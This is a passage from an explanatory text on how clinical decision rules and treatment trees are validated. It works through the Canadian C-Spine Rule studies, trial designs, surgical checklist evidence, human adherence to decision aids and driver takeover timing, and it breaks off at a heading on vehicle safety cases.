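Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the rule flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. In the derivation study of the C-Spine Rule, Stiell and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 42.5%. With 151 important injuries among 8,924 patients, these percentages imply roughly the following counts:

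| | Important injury | No important injury |
|---|---|---|
| Rule recommends imaging | 151 | 5,040 |
| Rule recommends no imaging | 0 | 3,730 |

The rule would send 58.2% of patients for imaging, and only about 3% of those have an important injury. Its accuracy, the share of patients it classifies correctly, is 43.5%. A rule that never images anyone would be 98.3% accurate, because that share of patients has no important injury, but it would miss all 151 patients who do.

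Accuracy weights missed injuries and false alarms equally, which makes no sense here. A patient sent home with an unstable neck fracture may end up paralysed, while an unnecessary X-ray takes some time and money and exposes the patient to some radiation. A rule meant to exclude serious injury must therefore meet a limit on missed cases before anything else is considered. Stiell and colleagues planned to require a sensitivity of at least 99% and then choose the rule with the highest specificity and the fewest variables. Sensitivity and specificity conflict, since each added risk factor may catch another injury but also sends more healthy people for imaging.

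Sensitivity can't be the only requirement either, because imaging everyone would give a sensitivity of 100%. The plan also called for a 20% relative cut in imaging. About 70% of eligible patients had been getting X-rays, so imaging 58.2% would be a cut of about 17%, a little short of the target.

### Whether two doctors get the same answer

A rule is of little use if its answer depends on who examines the patient. To measure this, researchers ask two doctors to examine the same people independently. The share of patients on whom they agree is a misleading measure, because two doctors who both rarely report tenderness will agree most of the time by chance. The kappa coefficient corrects for this:

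κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two doctors each examine the necks of the same 100 patients. Both find tenderness in 20 patients, neither finds it in 60, and each doctor alone finds it in another 10. They agree on 80% of patients. Each reports tenderness in 30%, so they would agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

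Stiell and colleagues included a finding in the main analysis only if its kappa was above 0.6, so they would have excluded this one. They aimed for at least 200 double examinations. With that number, a measured kappa of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from 0.47 to 0.73, so a finding that just passed could have a true kappa below the cutoff.

### Deriving the rule from 8,924 patients

Doctors in ten Canadian emergency departments recorded 20 findings for each patient before any X-rays, then ordered imaging as they normally would. The researchers then used recursive partitioning, a method much like CART. They preferred it to logistic regression, the usual alternative, for a task where one kind of error matters far more than the other.

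The published interval for the sensitivity, 98% to 100%, matches the 3/n formula, which gives a miss rate of at most 3/151, or 2%. That formula puts the whole 5% chance of error at one end of the interval, while medical papers usually put 2.5% at each end. With 2.5%, the miss rate is at most 3.7/151, or 2.4%, because the natural logarithm of 0.025 is about −3.7. The lower limit for the sensitivity is then 97.6%, which also rounds to 98%.

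The formula assumes that the rule was fixed before anyone looked at the 151 injuries, but the researchers chose this rule because it caught them. The abstract of the 2001 paper describes the result as cross-validated. According to the methods paper, this meant comparing the rule's prediction for each patient with the actual outcome, without holding any patients back. The perfect score therefore came partly from the way the rule was chosen, and the interval is too narrow by an unknown amount. From the start, Stiell and colleagues planned a stronger test on new patients.

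The 100% also covers only "clinically important" injuries, defined as those that generally need surgery, a brace or a rigid collar. The rule missed one small fracture that the researchers classed as unimportant, although that patient wore a collar.

Not every patient had an X-ray, because the researchers thought it unethical to insist on one. After 14 days, a nurse telephoned those who hadn't had one with a questionnaire about pain, movement, use of a collar and return to work, and the researchers recalled anyone whose answers raised doubts. The questionnaire identified all 66 abnormal cases when they tested it on 389 patients who had already had X-rays. They excluded patients they could neither X-ray nor reach.

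### The fixed rule on new patients

*The Canadian C-Spine Rule versus the NEXUS Low-Risk Criteria* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2003) tested the Canadian rule on 8,283 new patients in nine Canadian emergency departments. NEXUS is a rival American rule that clears a patient who meets all five of its criteria: no tenderness along the midline of the neck, normal alertness, no intoxication, no neurological findings, and no other injury painful enough to distract from the neck. The 394 doctors in the study worked out the result of each rule before imaging, and 169 of the patients had important injuries.

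| | C-Spine Rule | NEXUS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| Specificity | 45.1% | 36.8% |
| Patients the rule would image | 55.9% | 66.6% |
| Important injuries missed | 1 | 16 |

The percentages leave out the 845 patients whose doctors skipped the neck-turning step. If they were all counted as needing imaging, the C-Spine Rule's sensitivity would still be 99.4%, but its specificity would fall to 40.4%. If they were all counted as cleared, its sensitivity would be 95.3%, and its lead over NEXUS in sensitivity could be due to chance (P = 0.09). These figures imply that seven of the 169 injured patients were in this group. Assuming they were all cleared is probably too pessimistic, since a doctor who is unwilling to test a patient's neck is likely to order a scan.

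Other patients are missing altogether. According to AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors, doctors did not enrol 3,603 of the 12,521 eligible patients, and 635 had no outcome assessment. If important injuries were as common among those 635 as among the assessed patients, about 13 of them had such an injury, and nobody knows whether the rule would have detected it.

The single miss matters less than the rule's success on patients who had played no part in its design. The study also included 169 injuries, which meets the 2019 review's recommended minimum of 100 outcome events for external validation, though not the preferred 200. But the developers ran the test themselves, in the same country and the same kind of department, so it provides little evidence that the rule would work in rural clinics or ambulances.

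### What changed in 12 hospitals

An accurate rule may still make no difference if doctors ignore it or already do what it recommends. In *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule*, Stiell, Clement and colleagues (2009) tested the rule's effect on care. They paired 12 Canadian hospitals by type and by how often they imaged the neck, and a computer randomly chose one hospital in each pair to adopt the rule. Randomising hospitals instead of patients makes sense for a rule like this, because doctors who have learned it can't unlearn it when they treat control patients.

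Doctors at the six chosen hospitals agreed to follow the rule. They had a one-hour class, pocket cards and posters. The radiology department would not process a request until the doctor had ticked the rule's criteria or given a reason for overriding them. The researchers compared a year before the change with a year after it, covering 11,824 patients. They then followed the hospitals for a third year, when the reminders were withdrawn and the hospitals did not know that data collection was continuing.

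| Share of patients imaged | Year before | Year with the rule | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hospitals that adopted the rule | 61.7% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Six control hospitals | 52.8% | 58.9% | 61.7% |

Stiell and colleagues estimate that the rule reduced imaging by 14.5 percentage points, adding the 8.4-point fall at hospitals that adopted it to the 6.1-point rise at those that did not. The rise counts as a benefit of the rule only if imaging would also have risen at the adopting hospitals without it. There is some reason to doubt this, because the groups started almost nine points apart despite the matching, and groups that start unusually high or low often move back toward the average by chance. But that would bring the two groups together. These groups crossed over and kept moving apart, which suggests that the rule had a real effect.

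The relative fall at the adopting hospitals was still smaller than planned (12.8% against a target of 15%). Seven of the 12 hospitals had taken part in the earlier validation study, so their doctors may already have changed their habits. Community hospitals, most of which had not taken part, had a larger fall than teaching hospitals (18.0% against 9.5%), though this could be due to chance.

The evidence on missed injuries is weaker. The rule flagged all 23 important injuries for which doctors had filled in the form well enough, but with so few injuries, the confidence interval for the share it catches runs from 85% to 100%. The form was also part of the imaging request, so the count includes only patients whom a doctor was already sending for a scan and would leave out anyone who went home because of a wrong answer.

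The researchers looked for such patients separately, by checking return visits for 30 days and the logs of the neurosurgical centres that normally take these hospitals' patients. They found none. Based on the imaging rate, about 1,700 patients at the adopting hospitals had no imaging in the year with the rule. By the 3/n formula, up to 0.18% of them, or about 1 in 570, could have had an important injury, assuming the search would have found every case.

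The trial was also meant to measure length of stay, patient satisfaction and costs, but the funding agency cut the budget. The trial supports the claim that the rule reduces imaging without an obvious rise in missed injuries, but any financial savings can only be inferred from the reduction in scans.

### Why a rule can fail somewhere else

A new hospital may have different patients. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, neither the C-Spine Rule nor NEXUS is sensitive or specific enough for patients with major trauma. These patients are often not fully alert, and the C-Spine Rule's developers did not intend it for them.

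Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the risk to a cleared patient rises when the condition is more common. Take a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 42.5%. If 1.7% of patients have an important injury, as in the derivation study, the chance that a cleared patient has one is

(0.02 × 0.017) / (0.02 × 0.017 + 0.425 × 0.983) = 0.08%,

or about 1 in 1,200. If a trauma centre sees important injuries in 10% of its patients, the same calculation gives about 1 in 190. Doctors there might reasonably decide that the rule clears too many people.

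Measurements can also differ between hospitals. The septic-shock tree described earlier adds vasopressin for some patients with a mean arterial pressure of at most 57 mm Hg and epinephrine for those above it. If a hospital's readings run 3 mm Hg too high, those with a true pressure between 54 and 57 would get epinephrine instead of vasopressin. CT scans find small neck fractures that plain X-rays miss, so the same neck-injury rule may appear to miss more injuries in a hospital that uses CT.

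Agreement between staff applying the C-Spine Rule also varies by profession, with published kappa values ranging from 0.60 between nurses and physicians to 0.93 among paramedics. Vaillancourt, Charette and colleagues (2020), in *Pragmatic Strategy Empowering Paramedics to Assess Low-Risk Trauma Patients*, planned a new trial for ambulance crews instead of relying on the results from hospitals. In its stepped-wedge design, every group eventually adopts the rule, but in random order, so groups that have not yet started serve as a comparison for those that have.

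The benefit of a rule depends on how often doctors ordered imaging before adopting it. Stiell and colleagues believe that American emergency departments image more than 90% of such patients, so a rule that selects 55% for imaging could avoid many scans there. A hospital that already images half of them could end up doing more scans under the rule.

A rule's results can vary widely between settings. The developers of NEXUS reported a specificity of 12% in a study of more than 34,000 patients, compared with 36.8% in the Canadian study. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have interpreted the criteria differently. The Canadian researchers had found that doctors often disagreed about who was intoxicated and whose other injuries were distracting.

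When a rule does poorly at a new site, its users can update it, but they need new evidence on how it performs for the patients affected by the change. Suppose a hospital raises the C-Spine Rule's age limit from 65 to 70. Patients aged 65 to 69 with no other high-risk factor now go on to the later questions. If a validation study included eight injured patients from this group and the new version caught all eight, the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate in the group would be 31%. An update that affects few patients may therefore need a large study to include enough injured patients from the affected group.

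### Treatment trees change the patients they meet

Stiell and colleagues could score two rules for deciding who needs neck imaging on the same patients, even if doctors had followed neither rule, because an X-ray does not change whether a neck is broken. Doctors in the 2003 study imaged about 76% of patients, far more than either rule required, and the comparison was still valid.

With a treatment tree, the outcome depends on the action, and a new patient, like an old record, shows the result of only one treatment. In a closed loop, the tree's early choices also lead to states that may be rare in the records. A tree that starts vasopressin sooner will, a few hours later, be deciding about patients whose blood pressure has already responded to it. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) makes this point about testing at other sites, arguing that a policy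 has to remain reliable in the states it creates, and that the further it departs from normal practice, the less of it anyone has tested.

Zhao arranges the evidence for such policies on a ladder with six rungs. The last column applies them to a tree for septic shock.

| Rung | Question | What it would involve for septic shock |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem match real care? | Doctors review the measurements, drugs and outcome, and check whether a recorded order means that the patient got the drug |
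| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Enough similar patients received each drug, and the records include the reasons |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates with intervals, and comparisons with simple rules |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | New estimates for subgroups, other hospitals, and other definitions of success |
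| Prospective study | Does the policy help in everyday work? | Silent running, limited use, then a controlled trial |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring of advice, outcomes and overrides, with a way to withdraw the tree |

Most published work stops at the first four stages, all of which researchers can complete at a desk. Zhao suggests that each study should state the highest stage it has reached, so that readers don't mistake an estimate for a clinical result. The septic-shock tree would count as retrospective analysis. The OVISS vasopressin policy would count as externally validated because its developers applied it unchanged to other hospitals' records, but that test did not show what happens when doctors use the policy.

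The ladder is a proposal about good practice based on one author's selective review of the literature, and it does not show which policies succeed. Its order is sensible for dangerous treatments, but a trial can come much earlier for a text message that reminds people to exercise. Zhao accepts that more immediate and irreversible actions should require more evidence.

### Silent running

In a silent trial, the tree runs on live data and a computer logs its advice, but the staff treating the patient don't see it. The trial puts patients at little risk and can reveal faults that tests on old records miss. For example, a laboratory may take a blood sample at 8:00 and report the result at 10:00. If the database files the result under 8:00, a tree tested on old records can use it two hours before it would be available on the ward.

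A silent trial can also show how often the tree's advice would differ from the doctors' decisions, and how often a patient is unlike those in the records. Doctors can review the disagreements before anyone acts on the advice. For a one-off diagnostic rule, a silent trial can also measure sensitivity and specificity, since the true diagnosis does not depend on the rule.

A silent trial, which logs the tree's recommendations without showing them to doctors, can't measure the benefit of a treatment. Suppose the tree recommends half a dose of a blood pressure drug on Monday and the doctor gives a full dose. The tree's recommendation on Tuesday may be sensible, but it is for a patient who has had the full dose. After the first disagreement, the log contains separate suggestions rather than a course of treatment chosen by the tree. The log also can't show whether doctors would have followed the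 advice or found it a nuisance.

### Randomised comparison

To find out whether a treatment tree helps, researchers have to randomly choose which patients' care it influences. Sicker patients are then equally likely to end up in either group, even if nobody recorded what makes them sicker. This removes the confounding that affected the estimates in the previous section.

The difficulty is size. The pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs mentioned earlier put the relative risk of death at 0.95, and a tree that only improves the timing of such drugs may well do no better. If 40% of patients die under usual care, a relative risk of 0.95 means 38%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between death rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

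n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. For 40% and 38%, n is about 9,300, or 18,600 in total. The C-Spine trial could manage with a planned 9,600, even though it randomised whole hospitals, because it was looking for a drop of 11.4 points in imaging.

Randomising hospitals instead of individual patients would require even more patients, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The required total is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 300 patients per hospital and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 4, and the trial would need some 74,000 patients. Randomising individual patients avoids this increase, but doctors may apply what they learn from the tree to patients in the control group. This is less of a problem in a trial of two fixed thresholds, like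 the vasopressin trial in Utah and Idaho, because the protocol sets the threshold for each group.

Micro-randomised trials need fewer people. They randomise each decision, such as whether a phone app sends a reminder this afternoon, so one person provides many comparisons. This design works when each decision's effect appears quickly and soon fades. It is poorly suited to septic shock, because a drug given in the first hour still affects the patient in the fifth hour, and the outcome that matters most is survival.

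A trial of a tree's advice also measures the combined effect of the tree and the doctors who use it. If doctors already do what the tree recommends for half of the patients and ignore its advice for half of the rest, the tree changes care for only a quarter of patients. If the change lowers the death rate among those patients by four percentage points, the overall rate falls by one point, which a trial of ordinary size would probably not detect. To interpret such a null result, researchers need to record what the tree advised, what the doctor did, and why. Zhao asks researchers to specify in advance when doctors may override a policy and how the analysis will treat those cases.

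After a successful trial, the hospital still has to check whether the benefit lasts as patients, staff and treatments change. This becomes harder once everyone follows the tree, because the new records no longer include similar patients who were treated differently. The C-Spine researchers still had six control hospitals in the third year, so they could see that imaging stayed low at the hospitals using the rule while it rose at the others. A hospital that adopts a treatment tree for all its patients loses that comparison unless it keeps some of the choices random or introduces the tree in stages.

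## What changes when people carry out the steps

When people carry out a tree's steps, testers need to test the tree and the person together. A nurse may skip a question, misread a measurement or act too late. She may also decide, sometimes correctly, that the tree is wrong. Testers therefore need to know how often people depart from the tree, and in which cases.

### The failure rate of the tree and the person together

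Suppose that a treatment tree fails in 1% of cases when staff follow it exactly, and that usual practice fails in 4%. Staff follow the tree in 70% of cases and fall back on usual practice in the rest. The combined failure rate is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.9%.

This holds only if the cases in which staff deviate are no harder than the others. Here are the same overall rates for 10,000 invented cases, of which 1,000 are hard:

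| | Failures in 9,000 easy cases | Failures in 1,000 hard cases | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree followed exactly | 45 (0.5%) | 55 (5.5%) | 100 (1%) |
| Usual practice | 180 (2%) | 220 (22%) | 400 (4%) |

Staff still deviate from the tree in 3,000 cases, but these now include all 1,000 hard ones. There are 35 failures in the 7,000 easy cases where staff follow the tree, 40 in the 2,000 easy cases where they deviate, and 220 in the hard cases, for a total of 295, or 2.95%. If all 3,000 deviations were in easy cases, the total would be 145, or 1.45%. Two hospitals can therefore both have 70% adherence while one has about twice the failure rate of the other.

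The general formula is

F = T + d · (P − Q).

F is the combined failure rate, T is the tree's failure rate when everyone follows it, and d is the share of cases in which people deviate from it. P is the rate at which people fail in those cases, and Q is the rate at which the tree would have failed in them. Deviations do harm when P is larger than Q and help when P is smaller.

Suppose experienced staff override the tree in only 300 of the 10,000 cases, including 60 of the 100 it would get wrong. The tree's failure rate on the overridden cases, Q, is then 20%. If the staff fail in 20 of those 300 cases, their failure rate, P, is 6.7%, and the combined failure rate across all 10,000 cases is 0.6%. Strict adherence to the tree would have given 1%, so a manager who insisted on it would cause 40 more failures.

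Q is the hardest of these numbers to measure. Researchers can check a diagnostic rule afterwards by applying it to the recorded findings and comparing the result with the diagnosis. But when a doctor overrides a treatment tree, nobody knows what would have happened to the patient if the doctor had followed it. Researchers could answer this for a whole group of patients with a trial that randomly chooses which wards require a second opinion before an override.

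### Skipped steps and misread findings

The Canadian C-Spine Rule provides the clearest figures on skipped steps. In the 2003 study described earlier, Stiell and colleagues found that doctors did not test neck rotation in 845 of 8,283 patients (10.2%). The rule's measured sensitivity is 99.4% if those doctors would have sent all 845 for imaging, and 95.3% if they would have sent none.

Doctors X-rayed almost all the patients they had not asked to turn their heads, according to *Canadian C-Spine Rule Better Than NEXUS Rule* (Ebell, 2004). The researchers suspected that doctors were uncomfortable asking these patients to move their necks before an X-ray. The skipped step therefore worked like an extra branch that led to imaging. It would raise the share of patients imaged from 55.9% to about 60.4%, adding unnecessary scans but not missed injuries.

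The doctors' caution may have been justified. Of the 845 patients whose doctors skipped the neck test, seven had an important injury. That is about 1 in 120, compared with about 1 in 3,300 among patients the rule cleared. The comparison is not quite fair, because some of the 845 would have failed the test and gone for imaging anyway. Still, it does not suggest that doctors skipped the test only in patients who were obviously fine.

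Paramedics made similar errors. Vaillancourt and colleagues report that paramedics left out the neck test in 166 of 1,949 patients (8.5%) and misread the mechanism of injury as dangerous in another 154 (7.9%). Both errors are cautious, since they lead towards immobilising the patient.

None of these 320 patients had a neck injury, but that is weak evidence that the errors were harmless. Only 12 patients in the study had an important injury. If those injuries were spread at random, about two would be expected among the 320, and there would be none about one time in nine. The paramedics also did not attempt the neck test on any of the 12, so the study can't show how well they would perform it on a patient with an important injury.

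The paramedics' near-perfect agreement with one another doesn't show that they applied the rule correctly, because two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

A misreading can also happen after the tree's last step. In the 2003 study, doctors were not using the rule to guide care, and they sent home nine patients with important neck injuries they had not identified. All nine came back or were recalled, and none had lasting harm. A doctor had misread the X-ray as normal in seven cases, the X-ray was normal in another, and one patient had no X-ray. A perfect rule about whom to X-ray could therefore have helped at most one of them. A validation study that stops at the leaf "image the neck" would not account for most of these missed injuries.

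### Two studies of the same kind of checklist

Small lapses add up when a procedure has many steps. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item list from the World Health Organization in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams confirm items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The list has hardly any branches, so it is not a decision tree, but the same problems arise when people carry out either one.

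The researchers recorded six of the safety steps for each patient, such as a sponge count at the end. Teams completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% after. If the six steps were equally likely and independent, teams would have completed each one about 84% of the time before and 91% after. A team can therefore complete each step about 91% of the time and still miss at least one in 43% of its operations.

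After hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Five years later, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) reported almost no change after the whole province had adopted such checklists.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
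| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Measure of adherence | six steps, recorded for each patient | hospitals' own reports of whether teams used the list |
| Adherence after adoption | 56.7% | 92%, later at least 98% |

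The Ontario study was too large for chance to explain why it did not find a halving of deaths. Its odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 1.03, which excludes a reduction that large.

Part of the difference may come from the patients. A fifth of the Ontario operations were on eyes, and about 61% were day cases, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals, so there was less harm to prevent in Ontario. In the richer four of the eight hospitals, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance.

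Hospitals also introduced the list differently. Each of the eight had a local leader, a full-time data collector, and a visit from the researchers. Each started with at most four operating rooms. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish their adherence but did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of special programme.

The two adherence figures measure different things, so Ontario's 98% doesn't mean that its teams were more thorough. A nurse who ticks a box to confirm that the list was used may be recording a careful check or a hurried reading. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* covers an editorial by Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, who doubted the hospitals' figures. Colorado hospitals likewise said that checklists were standard practice, but a survey found inconsistent use. Biffl, Gallagher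 and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, therefore sent trained observers to watch 854 operations. A decade later, Mohammed, Abobakr and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Surgical Safety Through Checklist Compliance*, still describe compliance as inconsistent, especially where resources are limited.

Even with a precise count of completed surgical checklists, researchers can misjudge the checklist's effect. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% for those patients and did not fall for the others. But when critics blamed Ontario's result on poor use of the checklist, the researchers replied in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) that teams skip it mostly in emergencies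 and other high-risk operations. Patients with a completed checklist would then do better even if the checklist had no effect.

The same pattern could also hide a real effect. Suppose a completed checklist halves the risk of death, and Ontario's teams completed it in 39% of operations. If those patients were at average risk, the death rate would fall by about 20%, from 0.71% to 0.57%, which is at the edge of the Ontario interval. If they were low-risk patients who accounted for only 20% of deaths, the rate would fall by 10%, to 0.64%, close to the 0.65% that Ontario recorded. Ontario's result is therefore consistent with either a checklist that has little effect or a powerful one that teams left out for high-risk patients. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know which steps each patient's team completed and how ill the patient was.

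The 2009 result is open to doubt as well. Both studies compared outcomes before and after adoption without control hospitals, so other changes could have affected the results. Staff in the eight hospitals may also have worked more carefully because they knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues found that the improvement remained significant after they allowed for whether an observer was in the room, but staff knew about the study either way. Urbach and colleagues also argue that halving deaths is implausible, since earlier estimates suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths.

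### Steps done late

A correct step can still fail if it is done at the wrong time. Haynes and colleagues counted preventive antibiotics as properly given only if the patient received them within 60 minutes before the first cut, so giving the right drug outside that window counted as a failure. By this measure, correct use rose from 56% to 83%, according to MDedge's *reliance checklist cuts surgical deaths*.

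Adherence is harder to measure in resuscitation because the steps repeat. In a cardiac arrest, guidelines tell the team to check the heart rhythm every two minutes. Suppose a team checks at 2:00, 4:10, 6:50 and 9:40 in the first ten minutes. Five checks were due and the team made four, so its adherence is 80%. If each check must come two minutes after the previous one, give or take 15 seconds, only the first two count and adherence is 40%. Any report that gives an adherence figure for a timed procedure should also give the tolerance used.

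The delays also change the patient's state at the next decision. If a patient's rhythm became treatable with a shock at 4:30, the team in this example would not find the change until 6:50, whereas a punctual team would have found it at 6:00. A record of only the order of the steps would show no error.

### Taking back control of a car

An automated car that reaches the limits of its policy may hand control to the driver. The driver must then notice the alert, look at the road, find the hazard, take hold of the wheel or move a foot to the brake, choose between braking and steering, and do it. People who have been reading or talking start these steps without the information that an ordinary driver already has.

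The time a driver has to start braking after an alert follows from the same algebra as the braking threshold in the invented driving tree. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 30²/12, or 75 m, to stop. If the alert sounds 250 m before the lorry, the driver has (250 − 75)/30, or 5.8 seconds, to start braking. A driver who starts one second later than that hits the lorry at 19 m/s (68 km/h).

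The average response time is a poor measure of safety. If drivers took four seconds on average but one in ten took longer than the 5.8 seconds available, one takeover in ten would end in a collision. An engineer needs to know how often drivers respond too late. By the 3/n rule, showing that fewer than 1% of takeovers are late would take 300 takeovers without a late one.

A fast response can hide errors. A driver may touch the wheel within a second and only then start to look for the hazard, or may swerve quickly into an occupied lane. A test should therefore time each step, up to the first effective braking or steering, and judge whether the action was right.

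Volunteers in a simulator who expect a takeover alert every few minutes will probably respond faster than commuters who have had none for six months. Researchers can reduce this difference by giving each volunteer a single unexpected alert after a long uneventful drive, but each volunteer then supplies only one measurement.

### Deliberate overrides and wrong advice

Someone who overrides the tree knows what it recommends and chooses something else. In the records, this can look the same as forgetting a step. The doctors who did not test neck rotation may have forgotten to, or they may have judged it unsafe, and the researchers could only speculate about which. More training might help if the doctors forgot, but if they were worried about particular patients, the rule's developers would want to know what those patients had in common.

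The opposite error is to follow the tree when it is wrong. Measuring adherence cannot detect this error, because the person has done what the tree recommends. The apartment-price experiments described earlier give some reason for concern, since people who could see a model's formula were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

A good tree can also make such errors harder to catch. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, a nurse who uses it ten times a week sees a wrong recommendation about once every ten weeks. She gets little practice at recognising errors and, after many weeks of correct recommendations, has reason to trust the tree. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, staff caught 60 of the tree's 100 errors. If growing trust cut this to 20 while the number of needless overrides stayed the same, most of the benefit of human judgement would disappear, even though the adherence figures would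 improve.

### Experiments with flowcharts made by machines

The C-Spine Rule is based on patient data, and the surgical checklist is based on published guidelines. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) tests whether people can follow flowcharts that copy a computer's strategy. In a method that resembles distillation, a computer works out the best strategy for a game, and a second algorithm finds a short logical rule that imitates it. The researchers then translate the rule into plain-English questions.

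In the game, a monkey climbs a tree along one of six paths, and each path has three rewards, which may be negative. Before choosing a path, the player can click on rewards to reveal them, and each click costs $1 in game money. A good player reveals only the most useful rewards. The flowchart takes one possible click at a time and ends in "click it" or "don't click it".

Participants with a flowchart earned a bonus for following it, while the others earned one for a high score. The researchers measured agreement as the share of clicks that matched the flowchart's strategy and counted missing clicks as errors. The table gives medians for the participants and the average score of a computer that follows the flowchart exactly.

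| Version of the game | Agreement without and with flowchart | Score without and with flowchart | Score of the flowchart itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last rewards vary most | 46.6%, 74.1% | 33.3, 36.8 | 39.2 |
| First rewards vary most | 44.7%, 65.7% | 22.9, 24.5 | 28.5 |
| All rewards vary equally | 33.5%, 54.0% | 4.0, 6.2 | 7.0 |

People with a flowchart had higher median scores in all three games, although the difference in the second could be due to chance. They never reached the flowchart's own score, so a test of the flowchart alone would have overstated what they could achieve with it. In the first game, people without a flowchart already matched its strategy 46.6% of the time, so the 74.1% agreement among people who had one overstates its influence. Hospitals that measure adherence only after they introduce a tree don't have this baseline.

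The third flowchart was the most complicated, and its users had the lowest agreement despite receiving the most training. They had to answer practice questions with at least 75% accuracy, and the session took 51 minutes on average. The researchers excluded 30 of the 149 participants for needing four or more attempts at one of the quizzes. A hospital can't exclude its staff in this way, so adherence in ordinary use might be even lower.

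Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, suspected that the format was part of the problem. They gave 21 people the flowchart for the hardest game and another 21 a short list of steps for the same strategy. To remove other sources of confusion, they marked each relevant property of a reward with a colour. Average agreement was 68.8% with the flowchart and 85.2% with the list. People took 32 seconds per round with the flowchart and 21 with the list.

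This result doesn't mean that people follow lists better than trees in general, because people could use the flowchart only to check a click they were already considering, while the list gave them the next click. The C-Spine Rule is a tree, but its leaves give the next action, as the list did. The researchers wrote this list by hand and later built an algorithm that turns a logical rule into written steps.

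One experiment tested decision advice on 109 people, who could follow or ignore it. In one task, participants chose the cheapest of three mortgages after looking up interest rates. The advice was to look first at the rates for the final decades, which mattered most. The share of correct choices rose from 46.8% without advice to 80.7% with it. In the other task, people planned a road trip and paid to look up hotel prices. Agreement with the recommended strategy rose from 27.9% to 49.8%, so about half of their choices departed from the advice even when it was on the screen.

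In 35% of the trials in which people deviated from the strategy, they looked up the most immediate cost first, which is the habit the advice was meant to correct. In 21% they looked up nothing, and in 31% they began correctly but then left the strategy, usually at the second step. A designer could use this breakdown to decide whether to rewrite the first instruction or add a reminder after it.

These tasks differ greatly from an emergency. The participants worked alone at a computer, for bonuses of a few dollars at most, with no risk of harm to anyone. The numbers they revealed were exact, whereas a paramedic has to judge whether a crash was dangerous. The advice was also close to the best possible, so the experiments didn't test whether people would notice bad advice. On a ward, stress and interruptions might reduce adherence, though professional training and regular drills might improve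 it. Heindrich and Lieder (2024), in *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, acknowledge that earlier research of this kind used simplified problems. They found that a computer tutor improved people's strategies on a more realistic problem, choosing which projects to pursue, but people don't have to make that choice in seconds.

### What a usability test should record

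A usability test puts the people who will use the tree through realistic cases, with the real equipment and the usual interruptions. For each case, the testers should record:

- the true findings, as established by an independent expert or built into the simulation
- the findings as the user read them, including any question the user didn't answer
- the tree's recommendation for the true findings, and for the findings as read
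- the time of each step and of the final action
- the action, and the user's reason if it differs from the recommendation
- the best action in that case, and how difficult experts judged the case to be

Together, these records let testers distinguish the five kinds of deviation. Suppose a patient is 66, but the user reads her age as 60 and the C-Spine Rule clears her. The recommendations for her true and recorded ages differ, so the error is a misreading. If the user had read 66 and sent her home anyway, the error would be an override. If the recommendation is wrong for the true findings and the user follows it, the error is misplaced trust.

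Testers have to plant wrong recommendations to measure users' trust in the tree. If the tree is wrong in 1% of cases, 30 users working through 20 cases each would together see only about six errors. But if a fifth of the recommendations are wrong, users will soon become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work. One or two planted errors per person, late in the session, would be a reasonable compromise.

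Hard cases should make up a larger share of the test than of everyday work, because the combined failure rate depends heavily on them. The testers can then weight the results to match the real mix of cases. They should also count people as well as cases, because one person's errors tend to be similar. Twenty users with 50 cases each produce 1,000 results, but if the similarity ρ from the formula for hospital trials is 0.1, those results give only as much information as about 170 independent ones. If none of 30 users skips a step in a single trial each, up to 9.5% of all users might still skip it.

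## What approval of a tree policy for vehicles would require

Manufacturers combine proofs, simulations and road tests in a safety case, because a regulator could not sensibly approve a driving tree on any one of them alone. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### A safety case for a lane-change tree

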